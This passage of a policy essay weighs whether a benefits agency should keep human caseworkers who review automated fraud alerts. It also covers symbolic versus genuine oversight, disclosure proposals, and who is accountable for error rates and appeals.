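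Price's argument depends on what happens to patients the system wrongly flags, and on whether those it correctly flags can get treatment. Developers would also have to test the system in the clinics that will use it, because results from a well-staffed hospital may not hold there. The system should be compared with the care those clinics' patients get now, which may be none. The argument gives the benefits agency little reason to remove its caseworkers, since telephoning a landlord takes no rare expertise.

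Removing the human step is more honest than keeping it if the reviewer lacks evidence of her own, time to examine it or power to act on it, and the organisation won't change this. It is also more honest if tests show that her changes do more harm than good. Keeping her would suggest to claimants that somebody had considered their case, and would give the agency someone to blame. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that institutions disclose whether their human oversight is genuine or symbolic. An agency that had to admit its oversight was symbolic would have a strong reason to improve or drop it.

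Disclosing that a system is automated doesn't justify what it does. A 15.4% chance of fraud is too low to justify stopping a payment, whether a person or the system stops it. Without caseworkers, the agency could still send its text messages, but it would have to give up using alerts to stop payments. The law may also require a person to be involved in some decisions. The EDPS warns against using human reviewers to justify a defective system, and thinks organisations should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment.

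Once a system runs without a human reviewer, the agency that deploys it is responsible for the decisions. A named official should publish the error rate, explain individual decisions and make sure claimants can appeal to a person who can reverse them. The developer is responsible for its tests and for any faults it should have found. If no official will defend the error rate in public, the agency shouldn't let the system run without a reviewer.
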